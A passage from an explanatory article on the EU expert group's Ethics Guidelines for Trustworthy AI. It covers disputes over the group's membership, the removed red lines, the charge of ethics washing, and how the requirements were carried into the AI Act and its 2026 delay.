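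The experts later built the portal, called AI4SME, and by November 2023 they were building another for agriculture. A separate project on innovation under regulation began in 2021 and moved from principles to concrete guidelines and ways of measuring their effects.

### Talks and other publications

Fogelman Soulié does not appear to have defended the seven requirements in detail in her own name in any talk, interview or article. The closest example is a session on 22 June 2022, "From Data Spaces to Trustworthy AI", about arrangements for sharing data between organisations. The event page *Ms Françoise Soulié* lists her as a participant, but there seems to be no published record of her remarks.

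The biography on the same page adds that she co-chaired an AI working group at Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre. The guide on trustworthy AI cites Hub France IA's May 2025 white paper on attacks against AI systems for the countermeasures it describes. The guide credits the paper to the association's security working group without naming individuals, so it doesn't show whether she contributed, though her Campus Cyber experience would have suited her to the work.

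## Criticism of the group's process, and the replies

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, was its harshest critic. He signed the Guidelines and attacked them in a newspaper the same month. In the extracts from his article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on its subject. He thought that industry had too much influence over the group, that members had removed the absolute limits he had drafted, and that companies were using ethics to delay binding law.

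### Who had a seat

Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* counts 26 industry members, half of the group, by adding lobbying associations to the 23 company representatives. It found only four experts in ethics, and Metzinger also counted four philosophers. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) puts business at 26 of 56, perhaps because it includes people who joined as replacements. In a parliamentary answer, the European Commission (2022) gave a final figure of 23 out of 50 for companies. It listed six of the last ten members as civil society and four as public bodies, so companies outnumbered civil society by almost four to one.

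Klöver and Fanta add that the software company SAP in effect had three voices: its own AI expert, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the group had no academic expert on data protection. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only when one of its member unions gave one up. According to internal documents cited by EUobserver, the Commission had planned for more civil-society experts and fewer companies.

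The Commission replied that the group needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors because it had to write investment advice as well as ethics guidelines. That is a fair reason to include many companies, but it does little to justify letting the same 52 people decide the ethical limits on what those companies sell.

EUobserver also found that at least nine academic and civil-society members came from institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. Luciano Floridi, who headed an Oxford laboratory funded by Google and Microsoft, said funders had no influence on his work. Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe, said he had acted independently. Both may well be right about themselves, but Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher in Toronto, argues that academics who are critical of these companies are less likely to apply for such posts, so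 friendlier views are overrepresented among the available experts. The Commission says it scrutinised members' declarations of interest, but it refused to release them, so outsiders cannot verify this.

Smuha, the group's former coordinator, replies to the complaint about numbers that the consensus rule prevented any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. Some evidence supports this. When Google's representative proposed copying a passage from Google's own ethics guidelines, other members refused. But a consensus rule also makes it easy to block a text, particularly for members whose departure would embarrass the Commission.

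Palladino examined the members more systematically in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*. He coded the ideas in public statements by 40 of them or their organisations, preferring statements from before the group existed. He found broad agreement, with 28 holding that AI brings both potential and risks and 22 appealing to human or fundamental rights. They differed only on regulation. Business members warned against heavy-handed rules, while civil-society members wanted new legislation.

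This qualifies Smuha's recollection that the most controversial disputes often did not follow stakeholder lines. Her examples are artificial general intelligence and whether the Guidelines should include a principle of doing good, neither of which threatened anyone's sales in 2019. Affiliation did matter in the dispute over binding law, which threatened sales. Palladino could not establish who gave way to whom, because the meetings have no public transcripts.

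### What happened to the red lines

Metzinger's job in the group was to draw up red lines, uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. He worked with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

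According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä then told him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed. Pachl separately blames Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, for the removal of the term "red lines". Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. When the group finished its work, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) quoted her as saying that it "hasn't always been simple or straightforward" but that a diverse group had made great strides, which does not address Pachl's claim. Metzinger and Pachl both lost the dispute, so their accounts warrant some caution, but they are consistent with each other, and no one has published a different account in comparable detail.

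The December 2018 draft already discussed covert AI, citizen scoring, autonomous weapons and identification without consent as "critical concerns", so comparing it with the final Guidelines doesn't reveal the deletion. The European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the same phrase in its record of a January consultation with churches and humanist organisations. This suggests that the strongest language was removed before the public saw any text. If so, the 500 or so people who commented never had the chance to defend it.

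The group also dropped the principle of doing good, reducing the five principles in the draft to four in the final text. The draft's aim was trustworthy AI "made in Europe", and commenters objected that the same standards should apply to any system used in Europe, wherever its makers are. Commenters also asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs.

That section treats human dignity as absolute, so Metzinger's complaint that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles was wrong if taken literally. But he had lost something important. Without a ban on citizen scoring, a ministry can decide for itself whether its scoring system violates human dignity, and it will probably decide that it doesn't.

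The draft also had a passage on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness and machines that make their own moral judgements. Metzinger considered these very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The compromise was a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on text for the Guidelines, was also disappointed. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom 2019) reports that none of their writing made it into the final version. The group's disputes do not seem to have been simply between industry and ethicists, since academics resisted this passage and a Zalando employee helped to write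 the red lines.

Two months later, the group revived some of the red lines in its Recommendations, where it called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. However, Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) called other proposals, such as limits on tracking people's emotions, "maddeningly vague". More than 60 non-governmental organisations later asked the Commission for prohibitions.

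The AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. It addresses covert AI by requiring providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The Act does not cover military AI.

### Too vague, or too much ethics?

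Critics outside the group were more concerned with whether the Guidelines were usable. Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Lignes directrices en matière d'éthique pour l'IA*, an analysis for the think tank cep, called them a useful first step but too general to apply directly. They noticed that the safety requirement gives companies a perverse incentive to play down a system's risk, because the Guidelines call for protection in proportion to that risk but set no standard. They also found "societal well-being" unclear. For example, the Guidelines do not settle whether society is better off if software conducts fairer job interviews but some personnel managers lose their jobs as a result.

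Gasparotti and Hoffmann wanted developers to tell the public how they had resolved ethical conflicts, not just document their decisions. This would place little burden on companies and give outsiders something specific to challenge. They also wanted universities, parliaments and the public to take a larger part in the debate.

Smuha answers the charge of generality by saying that the group agreed on principles for all AI systems but did not believe one way of implementing them would suit every case. The pilot of the assessment list was supposed to supply the detail, and later work supplied more. In *Solving AI ethics?*, Gamerdinger and Willers trace how the early EU initiatives led to negotiations among experts in particular sectors, who tried to turn the general principles into usable guidelines.

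Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, argue that the vagueness had a purpose. They call "trustworthy AI" an empty signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning stays open so that people with different aims can unite behind it. For example, people who want new energy-saving technology and people who want to consume less can both support "sustainability". On their reading, lawyers, ethicists and industry could each find their own demands in "trustworthy AI", but the Guidelines put industry's demands first without saying so. Ethicists must then, they argue, either serve as a seal of approval or accept that they are in a political conflict with industry.

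The first half of this argument is convincing because it explains why 52 people could sign a text that several of them disliked. The second half depends on treating ethics and industry as separate camps, though Stamboliev and Christiaens admit that the two overlap in practice.

The Recommendations drew criticism from opposite directions. Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, was a member of the group. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* supported the aims of the Guidelines but insisted that they could only be a first step. By June the organisation was more critical. Its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* complained that the Recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights and asked for concrete policies in place of "so-called" trustworthy AI. Chivot (2019), in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*,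 welcomed the proposals on talent, research and regulatory sandboxes, but thought the group had overemphasised ethics and missed an opportunity to reform the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Unhappiness on both sides doesn't show that the group struck the right balance, since a report can be too cautious about both rights and data law. It can also miss the point, which is closer to the criticism made by Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), he faults the group for neglecting power and infrastructure in the digital economy. A small firm may answer every ethical question about its product conscientiously and still depend on a platform whose owner decides what data the firm can collect and on what terms.

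### Did ethics put off law?

Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. He argues that the longer the debate lasts, the longer a company can keep a business model that a law would disrupt. He also accuses governments of it, since a minister can appoint an ethics commission instead of legislating. He wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised", which a group of appointed experts could not have supplied.

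He also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and warned that a robust system in the hands of an unethical company would make the company's unethical behaviour more effective. The group could reply that such a system would fail the other two conditions in its definition, lawfulness and ethics. Metzinger objected less to the definition, however, than to the use of the term to decorate an investment strategy. But in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), he called the basic European idea absolutely right and said trustworthy technology could be a selling point against American and Chinese competitors.

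The group did delay its discussion of legislation at least once, suspending it in November 2018 because it feared that the Guidelines would be late. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for that work, and their preliminary talks had already become heated. DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws, and Klöver and Fanta conclude that the pause suited it. It probably did, but the nine-month deadline is enough to explain the pause, and the group still published the Recommendations in June 2019.

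Smuha thinks that complaints about voluntary guidelines were addressed to the wrong people, because the Commission had asked the group for voluntary guidance. Many EU laws already applied to AI, which partly explains why the Guidelines concentrate on ethical and robust AI and say little about what makes a system lawful. Nobody had announced a moratorium on new laws, and in its Recommendations the group asked policymakers to consider making traceability, auditability and advance oversight compulsory for systems that significantly affect people's lives.

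This defends the members well, but it is a weaker defence of the Commission, which decided that ethics should come first. Smuha also cites a promise Ursula von der Leyen made shortly before becoming Commission president, to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The Commission instead published a White Paper, a consultation document, in that time. Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

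Neither Klöver and Fanta nor EUobserver quotes Fogelman Soulié on any of this. Her signature on the Guidelines does not show whether she wanted red lines in them or thought companies had too many seats. The 2023 position paper on the draft AI Act does not answer the group's critics.

### From voluntary requirements to the AI Act

According to Palladino, the Commission found in its White Paper of February 2020 that existing law covered most of the seven requirements, and proposed additional duties, on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight, only for high-risk uses. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Smuha et al. (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, describe the proposal as an attempt to give effect to "lawful AI", the component that the Guidelines had left aside.

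EUobserver reports that the proposal used only five of the group's seven requirements. However, the footnote it quotes rejects "environmental and social well-being" as too vague for a legal act, and the group had counted that as one requirement, not two. The European Parliament tried to restore it, and Öko-Institut's *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act* praised the attempt.

The legislators listed all seven requirements in recital 27 of the final Act, part of the explanatory preamble, and described them as non-binding principles. The articles turn much of the principles' content into duties for high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants.

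| Requirement | Binding for high-risk systems | Voluntary, or left to other law |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A design that lets people supervise and override the system; competent supervisors | Whether to use the system at all |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, resilience, cybersecurity and continuous risk management | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality standards for training and test data | Privacy, which data protection law covers |
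| Transparency | Logs; instructions for the organisations that use the system; explanations of some decisions | Publishing ethical trade-offs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data; accessibility | Diverse development teams; consulting the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Telling workers before a system is used on them | Energy use and wider environmental effects |
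| Accountability | Documentation, quality management and reports of serious incidents | Outside audits of most systems |

For other systems, the requirements remain mostly voluntary. Article 95 encourages codes of conduct that draw on the Guidelines and cover matters such as environmental sustainability and inclusive design.

Environmental objections fared worst. At the January 2019 consultation, the Conference of European Churches objected that the draft lacked any concern for AI's environmental impact. According to the European Commission's record, the reply stressed how AI could help manage resources. Tech Policy Press' *Hope* finds the same attitude in the Act five years later, with legislators trusting AI to benefit the environment and doing little about the damage it does.

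Mantelero (2025) objects more broadly that the legislators organised the Act around levels of risk rather than principles designed for AI. He also notes that the work of putting the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment into practice is unfinished. That assessment is narrower than the one the expert group had in mind. Public bodies, banks that score borrowers, and insurers that price life and health cover must carry it out, but an ordinary private employer need not. The company with 1,000 applicants would buy a system whose maker had to check the data for bias, but the company could still skip the wider assessment of applicants' rights.

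Even the maker's duty has not yet begun, because the EU delayed it in 2026 by amending the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the regulation to 27 July. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for stand-alone high-risk uses such as recruitment, until 2 December 2027, and 12 months for AI in products such as machinery, until 2 August 2028.

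The legislators did not roll back anything already in force. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency duties still applied from August 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports two new prohibitions from 2 December 2026, one on apps that generate fake nude images of people and one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

If the charge of ethics washing is that voluntary principles would replace law, it has proved wrong, because a binding regulation now includes most of the requirements and versions of some of the red lines. The charge of delay is harder to dismiss, since a recruiter's software will not have to meet the high-risk rules until more than eight and a half years after the group published its Guidelines. But the voluntary phase, from the Guidelines to the Commission's proposal, can account for at most two of those years. The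 EU used the rest to negotiate the law, give companies time to prepare for it, and then postpone it.
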